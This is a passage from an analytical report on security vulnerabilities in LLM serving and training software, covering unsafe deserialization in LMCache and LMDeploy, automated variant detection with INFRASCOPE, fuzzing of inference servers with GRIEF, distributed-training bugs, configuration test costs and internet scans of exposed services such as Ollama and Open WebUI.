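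The LMDeploy case also shows why one project's repair may not suit another. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains that LMDeploy's developers switched to JSON and began checking each message against a fixed structure. Turning on ZeroMQ's authentication would not have been enough, because an attacker could use a web request to choose which machine the engine connected to. The engine might then have authenticated itself to the attacker's machine.

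### LMCache, October 2026

LMCache stores KV caches for inference engines. Engines have traditionally kept these caches in GPU memory. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *LMCache* that operators increasingly need to move them elsewhere so that different requests and engines can reuse them. One way to do this is to run LMCache as a separate server, which the engine's worker processes contact over ZeroMQ.

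On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that the LMCache server would run code sent by anyone who could connect to it. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) summarises JFrog's advisory. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, affected every stable release from 0.3.9 (October 2025) to 0.5.5, and no fixed version was available that day. JFrog gave it a severity score of 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach.

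A patch followed quickly. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which reproduces data from a GitHub advisory dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as fixed. The developers removed pickle from the connection and allowed only approved data types. They also changed the message format, so operators may have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

LMCache's messages already used MessagePack, the format Modular had adopted as a remedy. But according to OffSeq, LMCache had added a special message type whose contents it passed to pickle. As in LMDeploy, the server decoded the contents before it had properly checked the message. A reviewer who saw MessagePack in use might reasonably have assumed the program was safe, and a search for *recv_pyobj()* might not have found the problem.

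Whether an installation was exposed depended on how the operator set it up. By default, the server accepted connections only from its own machine, and a copy of LMCache running inside a single vLLM process didn't open the connection. But LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, made the server listen on every network interface. The official containers also ran it as root, the account with full control of the system. The developers changed both settings in 0.5.6. An audit of the Python code alone would have found the unsafe decoding but could have missed the configuration that made it reachable.

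There is no evidence that LMCache's developers copied the flaw from another engine. They released 0.3.9 a year after Meta had fixed its own version of the flaw, and announced a new architecture for the separate server in April 2026, five months after Oligo's report. Publicity about a flaw evidently doesn't ensure that developers of related software will recognise it in their own code.

Similar flaws can appear under different official categories. GitLab files SGLang's CVE-2026-3059 under CWE-502, unsafe deserialization, while OffSeq lists LMCache's flaw under CWE-306, missing authentication. Both labels are reasonable because an attacker needs both mistakes, but someone searching a catalogue for CWE-502 could miss LMCache's flaw.

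### How much AI projects overlap

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, took a broader approach. In this May 2026 paper, they used GitHub's search to collect 688 repositories of reusable software for building and running AI systems. Of these, 676 date from 2023 or later:

| Year | New projects in the collection |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 124 |
| 2024 | 142 |
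| 2025 | 262 |
| January to March 2026 | 148 |

The first three months of 2026 produced more projects than all of 2024. Some of the apparent growth may be because the researchers left out archived repositories. Projects that started in 2023 and were later archived would be missing, while newer ones had less time to be archived.

The growth is also mostly in software for agents, which accounts for 373 of the 688 projects. Another 149 are for serving and inference, and only 21 are platforms or training frameworks. The search terms included "agent-framework", "model-serving" and "rag", but none specifically for training or for preparing training data, so data preparation is largely missing from this evidence too.

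The team compared seven training frameworks, including LLaMA-Factory, ms-swift and verl, by checking file and folder names for signs of eight common features. Checkpoint recovery and a link to vLLM each appeared in six frameworks, but no feature appeared in all seven. The projects' introductory pages were also very similar in meaning, with a median score of 0.88 on an automatic measure. These comparisons show that the frameworks do similar jobs, but similar folder names are weak evidence of similar code.

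The researchers then collected 251 vulnerabilities published since January 2024. Of these, 232 had enough public detail to show how an attacker could trigger them. Several combinations of setting and flaw recurred:

- Requests that used up a server's resources accounted for 16 vulnerabilities in four projects.
- Ways around access controls accounted for 13 in four projects.
- Programs that fetched addresses chosen by an attacker accounted for 11 in seven projects.
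- Unsafe deserialization while loading a model accounted for 9 in five projects.

Dong and colleagues conclude that failure mechanisms recur across projects. This is plausible, and the ShadowMQ cases support it, but the groups are fairly broad. Two servers that run out of memory for unrelated reasons can fall into the same group. Researchers can use the counts to decide where to look for variants, but someone would still have to compare the code to confirm each one.

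All 251 vulnerabilities come from just 18 projects, so the data can't show how common variants are in the rest of the collection.

Variants of a flaw also occur within a single project. LlamaIndex supports many databases, each with its own connecting code. In the code for Couchbase (CVE-2025-1793) and DuckDB (CVE-2025-1750), developers inserted a document's identifier directly into a database command, so an attacker who controlled the identifier could change what the command did. Dong and colleagues count more than 17 flaws of this kind in LlamaIndex. Fixing one connector evidently didn't prompt anyone to check all the others in time.

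### A variant hidden behind a shell command

One pair of flaws in the paper explains why variants can be hard to find automatically. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift both help users train existing models further. Both can load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. In LLaMA-Factory, the flaw CVE-2025-53002 works as follows:

1. A user enters an adapter's location in a web interface. The location can be a Hugging Face repository that an attacker controls.
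2. The program passes the location from one function to another until it reaches the loading code.
3. The loading code calls PyTorch's *torch.load* function without adequate protection, and a malicious adapter can run code.

The route in ms-swift has the same beginning and end:

1. A user enters an adapter's location in a web interface.
2. The program puts the location into the text of a command, much as if someone had typed it into a terminal.
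3. It asks the operating system to run the command, which starts a new process.
4. The new process reads the location from the command and eventually calls *torch.load*, again without adequate protection.

A call graph of LLaMA-Factory can contain an unbroken chain from the web interface to *torch.load*, but in ms-swift the chain stops where the program passes a command to the operating system. The analyser treats that command as text, not as a call to another part of the same project, so the graph includes the web form and the dangerous loading function but no path between them.

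A simpler rule might still flag the command, but probably as command injection, where an attacker adds commands of their own. A developer could fix that by making the system treat the location only as a location. The warning would then disappear, but this flaw would remain because the new process would still open the malicious adapter.

Dong and colleagues found the variant with INFRASCOPE, a detector that matches known flaws by meaning rather than by exact code. They hid most of the ms-swift advisory's number, and they say they withheld identifying details for flaws that were still unfixed or under discussion with maintainers.

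### Why static analysis loses track

A static analyser usually looks for a route from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, where the data could do harm. It can follow ordinary function calls fairly well, but in an LLM toolchain the route often crosses a boundary that ordinary calls don't cross.

Python causes some of the difficulty. A program can choose a function while it is running, based on a name in a configuration file or a model's settings. The analyser then has to guess which function the name refers to. It may report routes that can never occur if it includes every possibility, or miss the real route if it includes only the obvious ones.

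The analysis also breaks where Python calls compiled C++ code. A Python analyser can't read the compiled function, and a C++ analyser can't read the Python code that calls it, so the C++ analyser may not detect that an attacker can control the input. Developers can connect the two by writing a short description of what each compiled function does with its data, but they have to update these descriptions as the code changes.

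GPU code makes analysis harder still. A C++ program places data in the GPU's memory and starts a kernel through the driver. The size of the data can affect whether the kernel stays within that memory, and that size may be known only when a request arrives. Some frameworks also generate kernels while they run, so an analyser can't find the final code in the repository.

Following data between separate processes is harder still, because they may belong to different projects. One program turns an object into bytes and sends them through a socket, a file or a command, and another turns them back into an object. A setting usually determines which program is at the other end, so an analyser needs both programs, the message format and the installation's configuration. For LMCache, this setting could be in a Kubernetes file that a Python analyser would normally ignore.

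Only 356 of the 688 projects in the collection use Python as their main language, so boundaries between languages are probably common. However, analysts don't always need to trace a whole route, because simple text searches work well once they know what to look for. A search for *recv_pyobj()* could have found several of the ShadowMQ flaws in seconds. A broader search for pickle would also catch cases such as LightLLM and LMCache, but analysts would have to rule out many harmless uses.

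### Testing an automatic search for variants

INFRASCOPE divides the work among three AI agents. The first agent describes where untrusted data enters in the known flaw, where it causes harm, and which check is missing. It also sorts the target project's files by purpose, such as loading models or running a web interface. The second agent reads the files most similar in purpose to those in the original flaw, then the code that calls them or that they call. The third agent checks each suspected flaw and, where possible, tries to demonstrate it harmlessly in an isolated container.

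In the paper's notation, *v\** is a known flaw in project *S\**, and the detector looks for a flaw *v* in another project *S* that meets two conditions:

Σ_V(*v*) ∼ Σ_V(*v\**) and Σ_R(*S*) ∼ Σ_R(*S\**)

The symbol ∼ means "is similar to". The first condition compares descriptions of the flaws, and the second compares descriptions of the projects. For the second, the detector averages five similarity scores, on features such as a project's users and dependencies, and generally keeps projects that average at least 0.5. This leaves fewer projects to search, but makes the detector less likely to find the same flaw in a project with a very different purpose.

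The researchers started with eight known flaws and searched 20 popular or actively maintained repositories. They compared INFRASCOPE with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter results from the static analyser CodeQL. They gave Claude Code the type of each flaw and its path through the code. They then labelled every reported candidate by hand.

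| | INFRASCOPE | Claude Code | Vulnhalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates reported | 31 | 64 | 26 |
| True | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| False | 7 | 39 | 16 |
| Share of reports that were true | 77% | 39% | 38% |
| Share of known positives found | 35% | 36% | 14% |
| Tokens used (millions) | 52 | 384 | 15 |

INFRASCOPE found almost as many flaws as Claude Code with far fewer false alarms. A maintainer would read about 1.3 INFRASCOPE reports for each real flaw, compared with 2.6 for Claude Code. According to the paper, the evaluation used DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout, so the Claude Code results appear to come from that model running in Anthropic's program. Stronger models have appeared since, so all three sets of results are probably out of date.

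The shares of flaws found are uncertain. The researchers counted 69 positives, but the three tools together reported at most 59 true candidates, and the paper doesn't explain where the rest came from. More importantly, the total leaves out any variant that nobody found, so the detector's real success rate could be well below 35%.

Across this test and a separate study of the agent OpenClaw, the team reports more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 11, and four had CVE numbers. The rest may also be real, since confirmation can take months, but for now the claim that they are depends mainly on the team's judgement.

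The flaw in LLaMA-Factory led to the most matches, with 12 in BentoML, Megatron-Bridge and ms-swift, although a single discovery could count as a match for more than one original flaw. These matches are evidence that problems with loading model files recur across training and serving software. But none of the eight original flaws came from a dedicated inference engine, so the experiment doesn't show whether INFRASCOPE would have found the ShadowMQ variants.

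Most of the seven false alarms involved trust boundaries. In IsaacSim, a robotics simulator, the detector flagged a notebook that ran code supplied by its user. The code did run, but notebooks are meant to run code, and the user already had permission. A successful demonstration can show that an action is possible without showing whether it should be allowed. Disagreements about PyTorch's communication between training machines raise the same question.

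Many of the 45 flaws the detector missed were in files it never reached. The researchers limited it to three rounds of inspection per project. GPT-SoVITS, a speech program with many similar web forms, had the most misses. When the researchers allowed more rounds, the detector found the relevant flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. More computing power can therefore help it find some of the flaws it missed.

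The paper also reports rare data on how analysis effort changes with project size. Just describing the 20 repositories took about 3.5 million input tokens and cost roughly $0.63. Dong and colleagues argue that unclear structure drives this cost more than the amount of code does. LlamaIndex, for example, required 536,000 tokens for 255,000 lines, while NVIDIA's NeMo required 213,000 tokens for 416,000 lines. But across all 20 projects, lines of code and input tokens have a correlation of about 0.83, so size alone accounts for roughly 70% of the variation in tokens. Structure clearly matters in some cases, but these figures don't support the claim that it matters more than size.

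Those costs also cover each project separately and exclude the work of tracing data from one project to another, which is likely to be the hardest part, according to the 2024 claim.

The experiment is limited in what it can show about how common variants are, because the researchers deliberately chose projects with close counterparts, where they had a good chance of finding matches. A random sample of the 688 repositories would give a better estimate, but checking it thoroughly would take much more work.

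Any search of this kind also needs a known flaw to start from. If all seven training frameworks shared an undiscovered mistake, INFRASCOPE would have no description of it to search with. Someone would first have to find one case by another method, such as running the software and watching it fail.

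## What tests on running software show

Running a program can expose a flaw that nobody has described, including one that depends on timing or on a setting outside the source code. A dynamic test shows what the software did, whereas static analysis and detectors such as INFRASCOPE work from what the code could do. But a test covers only the inputs and settings that someone tried, so an analyst learns much more from a failure than from a clean result.

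### What a test needs

A dynamic test needs an input format, a way to run the system and a test oracle. All three are harder to supply for LLM software than for a program that opens image files, where the input is a file, the program runs on a laptop, and a crash counts as a failure.

An inference engine groups requests into batches to keep the GPU busy, and the requests compete for space in the KV cache. A fault may depend on which requests overlap, how long they are and whether a user disconnects halfway through. A prompt sent on its own may never trigger the fault, so tests have to send a timed mixture of requests.

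Running an engine usually takes at least one GPU, and some features need several machines. Testing pieces of the code separately costs less but misses many problems. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents write code for inference engines, rescored the agents' work without the tests that start a model server and send it requests. Pass rates rose by 3.5 to 45.6 percentage points across 11 configurations, so some changes passed every smaller test but failed on a running server. The agents also did worse on GPU tasks that tested stored state or coordination between simultaneous operations. The benchmark measures programming rather than the search for vulnerabilities, but analysts have to understand the same behaviour.

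The hardest part of testing this software is the oracle, the check that decides whether it behaved correctly. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced 929 bugs from five engines to 28 root causes. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), more than 35% of the bugs led to problems such as wrong outputs or hangs instead of crashes, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss them.

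*Ekka* (2026) presents a benchmark of 17 such silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. In one, vLLM wrongly divided the final scoring layer of a Qwen model when it split the model across GPUs. The server kept running but returned less accurate scores, so a tester would need to know the correct scores to notice the error.

### Why a correct engine can give different answers

Comparing two runs of the same prompt can be an unreliable test for bugs, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

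GPUs keep more digits, but the same effect occurs in the long sums inside a language model. An engine may use different kernels for large and small batches, and those kernels may add numbers in different orders. A user's answer can therefore change because of other people's requests at the same moment, even if the engine always picks the most likely token and has no bug. The answers usually first differ where two tokens were almost equally likely. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answers can be very different.

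Engineers can remove this variation by making each result independent of the rest of the batch. *Detent* (2026) describes a way to do this in vLLM and SGLang at close to normal speed. In its tests, the researchers kept one request the same and changed the requests around it, its position in the batch, or how much of its prompt was already cached. In such a mode, any change in the output counts as a failure, which is a strict and simple oracle. But the mode can also change which kernels run, so the test might miss a flaw in the usual kernels.

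### How GRIEF tests a live server

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an oracle that tolerates some variation. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, tests a live inference engine in its normal mode. They assume the attacker is an ordinary customer of a shared server who sends only valid requests.

GRIEF's inputs are traces, which are timed lists of events such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. The fuzzer works in a loop:

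1. It plays a trace to the server and records delays, errors, memory use and activity in the KV cache.
2. It keeps traces that cause unusual behaviour or put the server under heavy pressure.
3. It alters these traces by shifting the timing, adding or removing events, or joining parts of different traces. For example, it can use one trace to fill the cache and then send a burst of requests from another.
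4. It replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions to check whether the problem is real.

Each request belongs to a prompt family whose requests all have identical text. GRIEF can therefore change the surrounding traffic without changing the prompt, which makes it easier to attribute a changed answer to the server.

The first of the oracle's three stages runs behavioural checks after every trace for signs such as timeouts, very slow first tokens, corrupted answers and cache memory that the server fails to release. A trace with any such sign is only queued for confirmation. In the second stage, GRIEF compares the original answer with a clean replay, using the probabilities the model gave to each token.

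The last stage examines the KV cache directly, for instance to check whether the engine reused one adapter's cache block for a request to another adapter. GRIEF reports such an anomaly only if it appears in at least two-thirds of the repeat runs. This stage can detect a problem before any answer changes, but it needs detailed information from the engine and different checks for different features.

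### The log-probability rule

Engines usually report a token's probability as its logarithm, so 100% becomes 0 and smaller probabilities become negative. GRIEF replays the request with the engine set to pick the most likely token each time. If the new answer matches the old one, it drops the case. Otherwise, it finds the first position *p* where they differ and calculates:

Δ = L_p(y′_p) − L_p(y_p)

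Here y′_p is the token from the replay, y_p is the original token, and L_p gives each token's log-probability in the replay. GRIEF treats the difference as harmless if the original token is among the N most likely tokens and Δ is below the tolerance ε. If either condition fails, it reports a true positive.

The following cases use invented probabilities, with N = 5 and ε = 0.5:

| Case | Replay token | Original token | Δ | Original token's rank | Result |
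|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 48% | 46% | 0.04 | 2nd | Harmless |
| Large gap | 90% | 2% | 3.81 | 2nd | Reported |
| Many similar choices | 12% | 9% | 0.29 | 6th | Reported |

The first two results make sense. Rounding could easily reverse a choice between 48% and 46%, but it is unlikely to turn a 2% token into the winner. The third result is more doubtful. The gap is small, and the rule reports it only because several other tokens were also plausible. A larger N would prevent this false alarm.

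The rule can also miss real flaws. Corrupted memory might change a close decision, which GRIEF would classify as rounding. An engine that is wrong in the same way every time would pass, because the replay would match. The wrongly divided scoring layer in *Ekka* is an error of this kind, and finding it requires a separate, trusted implementation of the model.

### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a small model with half a billion weights. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed 10. Two had CVE numbers. The paper's summary table accounts for only 13 of the findings:

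| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or shared state | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or loss of service | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The table includes all 10 confirmed findings, so the missing two must be unconfirmed, but the paper doesn't identify them. In July, the university's article *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) raised the totals to 16 vulnerabilities and four CVEs, with 10 still confirmed.

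The clearest result is a slowdown in vLLM. The team ran eight ordinary clients, which completed 3,618 requests in the first phase and typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for a first token. They then added one attacker, who sent a valid but unusually demanding request repeatedly, one at a time. During the next 47 minutes, only 16 ordinary requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and service returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

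The paper's overview gives the delay as 1,361 times the normal wait. The two medians imply a factor of about 1,550, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures understate the harm, because requests that never received a token have no waiting time to include.

The researchers traced the slowdown to the engine's main loop, which directs all of its work. The attacker's request added processor work to this loop, and the operating system repeatedly paused the loop. The GPU sat idle during these pauses, so a tester who watched only for an overloaded GPU could have missed the cause. An operator couldn't fix the problem by changing how the engine schedules requests, because the engine can't schedule anything while its main loop is paused.

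GRIEF found a crash in SGLang in about two minutes, after fewer than 200 attempts. The crash required four conditions at once: a heavily used cache, prompts of mixed lengths, simultaneous requests for the base model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one adapter. Together they made the scheduler track the loaded adapters incorrectly. SGLang handled each condition safely when it occurred alone. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) appears to describe this crash, since the version, adapter code and type of failure match.

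These cases support the idea that valid parts can create flaws when combined, although here the parts are features of one engine rather than separate projects. They also somewhat weaken the claim that such flaws are hard to find. Once the researchers had a suitable input format, they needed only two minutes on a single GPU to produce the SGLang crash. The main obstacle may have been that few people had tested overlapping requests this way.

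It is harder to judge how thorough GRIEF is, because its evaluation measures the effects of three chosen failures and doesn't compare GRIEF with a simpler fuzzer given the same time. The researchers note that other engines and distributed installations may need additional adapters and monitoring.

### A finding that rounding might explain

GRIEF's best-documented case of corrupted state received the identifier CVE-2026-7141. The researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, arithmetic problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, beside a normal request, and beside a request designed to trigger the flaw. In one example, the model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but beside the trigger request it left out one of the numbers and answered 63 in all ten trials.

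The researchers attributed this to faulty reuse of the KV cache. But GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) has marked the vulnerability as disputed since August, and OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked it as disputed in late October. The GCVE record quotes a third party who suggests that vLLM may have grouped the requests differently, changing the kernels and the rounding. It also notes that a proposed patch didn't fix the problem.

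The published evidence fits both a real flaw and a rounding effect. Three unrelated trigger prompts produced exactly the same wrong answers, so the researchers concluded that the trigger's text wasn't leaking into the victim's answer. A rounding effect could also depend on the shape of the batch rather than the words in it. The normal request caused no change, which favours a real flaw, but it may have produced a batch of a different shape.

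Another reason for doubt is that the example's correct and incorrect answers first differ at what looks like a near tie, between "24 times 2" and "24 multiplied by 2". GRIEF would normally dismiss a near tie under its own rule. The example doesn't include the log-probabilities, so readers can't check whether this was one.

A better test would repeat the experiment with vLLM's batch-invariant setting turned on. If the wrong answers continued, rounding would be a poor explanation. If they stopped, rounding would become more likely, though the setting might also have avoided the faulty code.

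The dispute also affects how much weight to give privacy claims. Brachfeld writes that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. That would be far more serious than a wrong sum, but the arithmetic experiment showed no sign of it. The dispute doesn't affect the evidence for the slowdown or the SGLang crash, because rounding can't explain a stalled server or a failed process.

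### Failures in distributed training

No equivalent of GRIEF's results exists for training, but two 2025 studies examined ordinary bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three frameworks that spread a model across many GPUs. The studies selected their cases in opposite ways, so they complement each other.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 bugs that developers had fixed, of which 168 were in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and only 9 in Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect results and failed installations. The main causes were misuse of programming interfaces, configuration errors, incorrect implementations and missing checks. Other causes came directly from distributed work, such as faulty communication between machines or two processes using the same data at once.

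The causes were hard to infer from the symptoms because nearly every type of cause could produce a crash, an incorrect result, a failed installation or poor performance. In one DeepSpeed case, machines were exchanging numbers in the wrong format. This triggered warnings about a feature users had switched off, so the warning system itself looked faulty.

A framework can also report a false status to testers. In Colossal-AI, a worker machine could fail without notifying the main one, so the command line kept reporting that everything was "running normally". An automated test that relied on this message would have recorded a success.

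Reproducing a failure can require a lot of hardware. One DeepSpeed error appeared only when a user trained a large model on eight A100 GPUs with 1,024 GB of main memory. When someone else tried to reproduce it with less hardware, the program hung for an hour without producing the error. Yu and colleagues recommend mock modes that imitate several machines on one computer. These would help with many communication problems, but probably not with an error that depends on filling a terabyte of memory.

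Most bugs were less difficult. About 48% needed changes to ten lines of code or fewer, while 20% needed more than 50. About 6% stayed open for over a month and received more than ten comments. The sample probably understates the difficulty because it contains only bugs that developers managed to fix, so a failure that nobody could reproduce would be missing.

Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, examined 849 problems that users reported with the same three frameworks. They left out reports linked to code changes, which makes their sample more about installation and use. They judged 45% of the problems to be specific to distributed frameworks, but the share varied greatly between stages:

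| Stage | Share of all problems | Share specific to distributed frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Installing and importing | 24.7% | Very low |
| Setting up communication | 9.3% | 94.9% |
| Preparing data and models | 6.0% | 39.2% |
| Training and evaluation | 49.8% | 58.2% |
| Inference | 10.1% | 44.2% |

A tester with one GPU could investigate most installation problems but few communication failures. The most common fix, in 37% of cases, was to change versions or dependencies. The same framework can therefore work in one environment and fail in another, so testers need to record all the surrounding software with each result.

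Some training bugs cause no visible symptoms, and rounding again makes them hard to recognise. *TTrace* (2025) compares numbers inside a distributed run with those from a reference version of the same program. It has to match each piece of data to its counterpart, then estimate how much difference rounding could reasonably cause. It detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and three new ones. The work later appeared at NeurIPS 2026 under the name nnTrace, according to the references in *Plumbline* (2026).

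### When a bug is a vulnerability

The two studies of training frameworks are useful mainly as evidence of how hard it is to reproduce and explain failures in this kind of software, since anyone investigating a vulnerability there would face many of the same obstacles. The 308 bugs and 849 user problems shouldn't be counted as vulnerabilities, because most training crashes harm only the person who started the job, and neither study reports how many of its bugs an attacker could use. The slowdown in vLLM is different because it lets one customer deny service to all the others.

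It isn't always clear whether a bug is a vulnerability. The fuzzer in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) found a PyTorch bug that received a CVE because of an incorrect calculation. PyTorch's compiler had combined several operations to save time and wrongly assumed that a value that could be zero would always be positive. Whether this matters for security depends on how the result is used. The error may be harmless in a photo filter, but it might let someone evade a fraud detector. The fuzzer also found a TensorFlow flaw that attackers could use for denial of service, which is easier to recognise as a vulnerability.

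### Fuzzers for deep-learning libraries

Before GRIEF, researchers had built many fuzzers for the libraries underneath the toolchain, mainly PyTorch and TensorFlow. These tools typically call one library function at a time with unusual inputs, then look for a crash or compare the results on a CPU and a GPU.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) tested how many real bugs deep learning fuzzers could find. The researchers collected 627 bugs that users had reported between 2020 and 2022 and judged that the fuzzers could apply to 257 of them. Together, the fuzzers found 22 bugs, about 9% of the 257 and 3.5% of all 627.

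Later tools found flaws that their predecessors had missed. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) reports ten bugs in PyTorch, eight of which were present in a version that two earlier fuzzers had tested. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) compares a new fuzzer with three older ones. The crashes that the new fuzzer found in PyTorch didn't overlap with those from any of the older ones. If each tool finds a different set of bugs, many more probably remain.

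More recently, researchers have used language models to adapt known bugs to other functions. The fuzzer in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) found 25 crashes in PyTorch 2.6, while the best competing tool found 7. The fuzzer also looked for several kinds of silent error. In an older version of PyTorch, however, a specialised crash finder found 24 crashes and the fuzzer found 22.

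These comparisons show progress, but they count only the bugs that the tools found, not the ones they all missed. The 2023 benchmark measures missed bugs, but its results are too old to describe current fuzzers. Even a perfect test of individual functions would provide little information about failures like the SGLang crash, which required a particular mixture of requests.

### Counting the configurations

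Thorough testing becomes expensive when the same engine can run in many ways. Suppose a team wants to cover these settings:

- 4 inference engines
- 3 attention kernels, which perform one of the model's main calculations
- 5 number formats
- 3 ways of dividing work between GPUs
- 2 cache settings
- 2 adapter settings (on or off)

This gives 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 720 configurations. Testing each for eight hours, the length of a GRIEF campaign, would take 5,760 machine-hours, or 240 days on one machine. The real total for this list would be smaller because not every kernel supports every number format.

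Cost alone doesn't rule out running these tests. At an assumed $3 an hour for a machine with one GPU, they would cost about $17,000, and 24 machines would finish them in ten days. Splitting work between GPUs would raise the price, but a large company could still afford it.

Keeping the results current would be harder. The GRIEF paper tested vLLM versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 in spring 2026, and by early July an advisory already referred to version 0.24.0. A team that repeated every test for every release would need the machines almost continuously.

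The list of settings above may also be incomplete. It doesn't include speculative decoding, in which the engine drafts several tokens with little computation and then checks them with the main model. The July advisory, NVD's *CVE-2026-54234*, describes a flaw in this feature that could let a valid series of requests produce an invalid token number and crash the engine for everyone. A team could test all 720 configurations and never encounter this flaw. Adding speculative decoding as an on-or-off setting would double the work to 1,440 configurations and 11,520 machine-hours.

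### Testing only some of them

Teams can reduce the work by testing a sample of configurations. In pairwise testing, they choose the sample so that every pair of settings from different groups appears at least once. The largest groups on the list are the five number formats and the four engines, so pairwise testing needs at least 5 × 4 = 20 configurations. Covering every combination of three settings needs at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60.

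| Method | Configurations | Machine-hours | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 720 | 5,760 | Settings missing from the list |
| Every pair | At least 20 | At least 160 | A guarantee of covering combinations of three or more |
| Every group of three | At least 60 | At least 480 | A guarantee of covering combinations of four or more |
| Random sample | 59 | 472 | Most failures limited to a few configurations |
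| Half an hour on each | 720 | 360 | Failures that take longer to appear |

Pairwise testing would be enough for a flaw that occurs whenever a certain engine uses a certain number format. But a flaw that also requires one particular kernel and one way of dividing the work would appear in only 4 of the 720 configurations. If every combination of these four settings were equally likely to be faulty, a pairwise plan with 20 configurations would have at most an 11% chance of including one of those 4.

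The four conditions behind the SGLang crash were in the traffic, so GRIEF probably wouldn't have found the crash if its traces had combined only two kinds of pressure at a time. A team could use pairwise testing to choose the server settings and still let the fuzzer mix many kinds of traffic under each one.

Random sampling makes a clean result easier to interpret. If a flaw affects at least 5% of the configurations, a random sample of 59 has a better than 95% chance of including an affected one. For the flaw in just 4 configurations, the chance falls to about 29%. The fuzzer must still trigger the failure, and the oracle must recognise it.

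Short runs let a team test every configuration, and GRIEF's two-minute discovery suggests that they can be worthwhile. A team could spend half an hour on each configuration, then give more time to those that behave strangely. This would be better at finding flaws that appear quickly than slow memory leaks or rare timing errors. Testing with small models also saves time, but it may miss failures that depend on a large model's memory use.

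Another option is to retest only the settings affected by each code change. But developers may misjudge which settings a change affects, especially if the change is in PyTorch or a GPU driver instead of the engine. Teams could also concentrate on the most popular configurations, which would protect the most people for a given amount of work, but they would need to know which versions and settings operators use.

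## What scans and decoy servers show about deployed systems

Operators rarely publish which versions and settings they use, but anyone can send a request to a server open to the internet. Researchers use the replies to estimate how many systems still run software with known flaws. They also set up decoy servers, or honeypots, to record what attackers try.

### How researchers identify a vulnerable server

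A scan for known unpatched vulnerabilities usually has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a fingerprint, a feature that identifies a product. For example, a server running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own hardware, replies "Ollama is running". Page titles, icons and standard port numbers also work.
2. They search for the fingerprint in an index such as FOFA or Shodan, whose operators regularly contact addresses across the internet and store the replies.
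3. They contact each address to check that it still answers, and read the version number, which many products report at a fixed web address.
4. They compare that number with the versions that security advisories list as affected.

The researchers don't attempt an attack, which could damage someone else's server, so a match doesn't establish that anyone could exploit the flaw there.

### A scan of 63,243 services

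Wang and colleagues used this method to follow up their catalogue of 529 vulnerabilities. They judged 233 of the flaws, in 21 projects, remotely exploitable. FOFA listed 353,211 services with matching fingerprints, but only 63,243 (17.9%) responded when contacted. Of those, 28,870 (45.6%) ran a version with at least one of the flaws.

| Product | Purpose | Found | Reachable | Affected | Affected share of reachable |
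|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dify | Building LLM applications | 41,438 | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | 67,490 | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama | Hosting models | 100,706 | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Gradio | Web demos | 26,610 | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| RAGFlow | Retrieving documents | 4,791 | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| TensorBoard | Charting training runs | 1,885 | 317 | 0 | 0% |
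| All 21 projects | | 353,211 | 63,243 | 28,870 | 46% |

Open WebUI, Dify and Ollama account for 91.6% of the affected services. About 66% of their reachable services were affected, compared with about 10% for the other 18 projects combined, so the overall figure of 45.6% depends heavily on the mix of products. As in the dependency maps, this concentration makes the problem more manageable, because updating three products could remove most of the known exposure in this scan.

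The researchers also counted service-vulnerability pairs, so a service with three flaws counts three times. They found 133,411 pairs, or about 4.6 for each affected service. An old RAGFlow server could match up to 12 flaws, but a single update might fix them all, so the number of pairs exaggerates the repair work.

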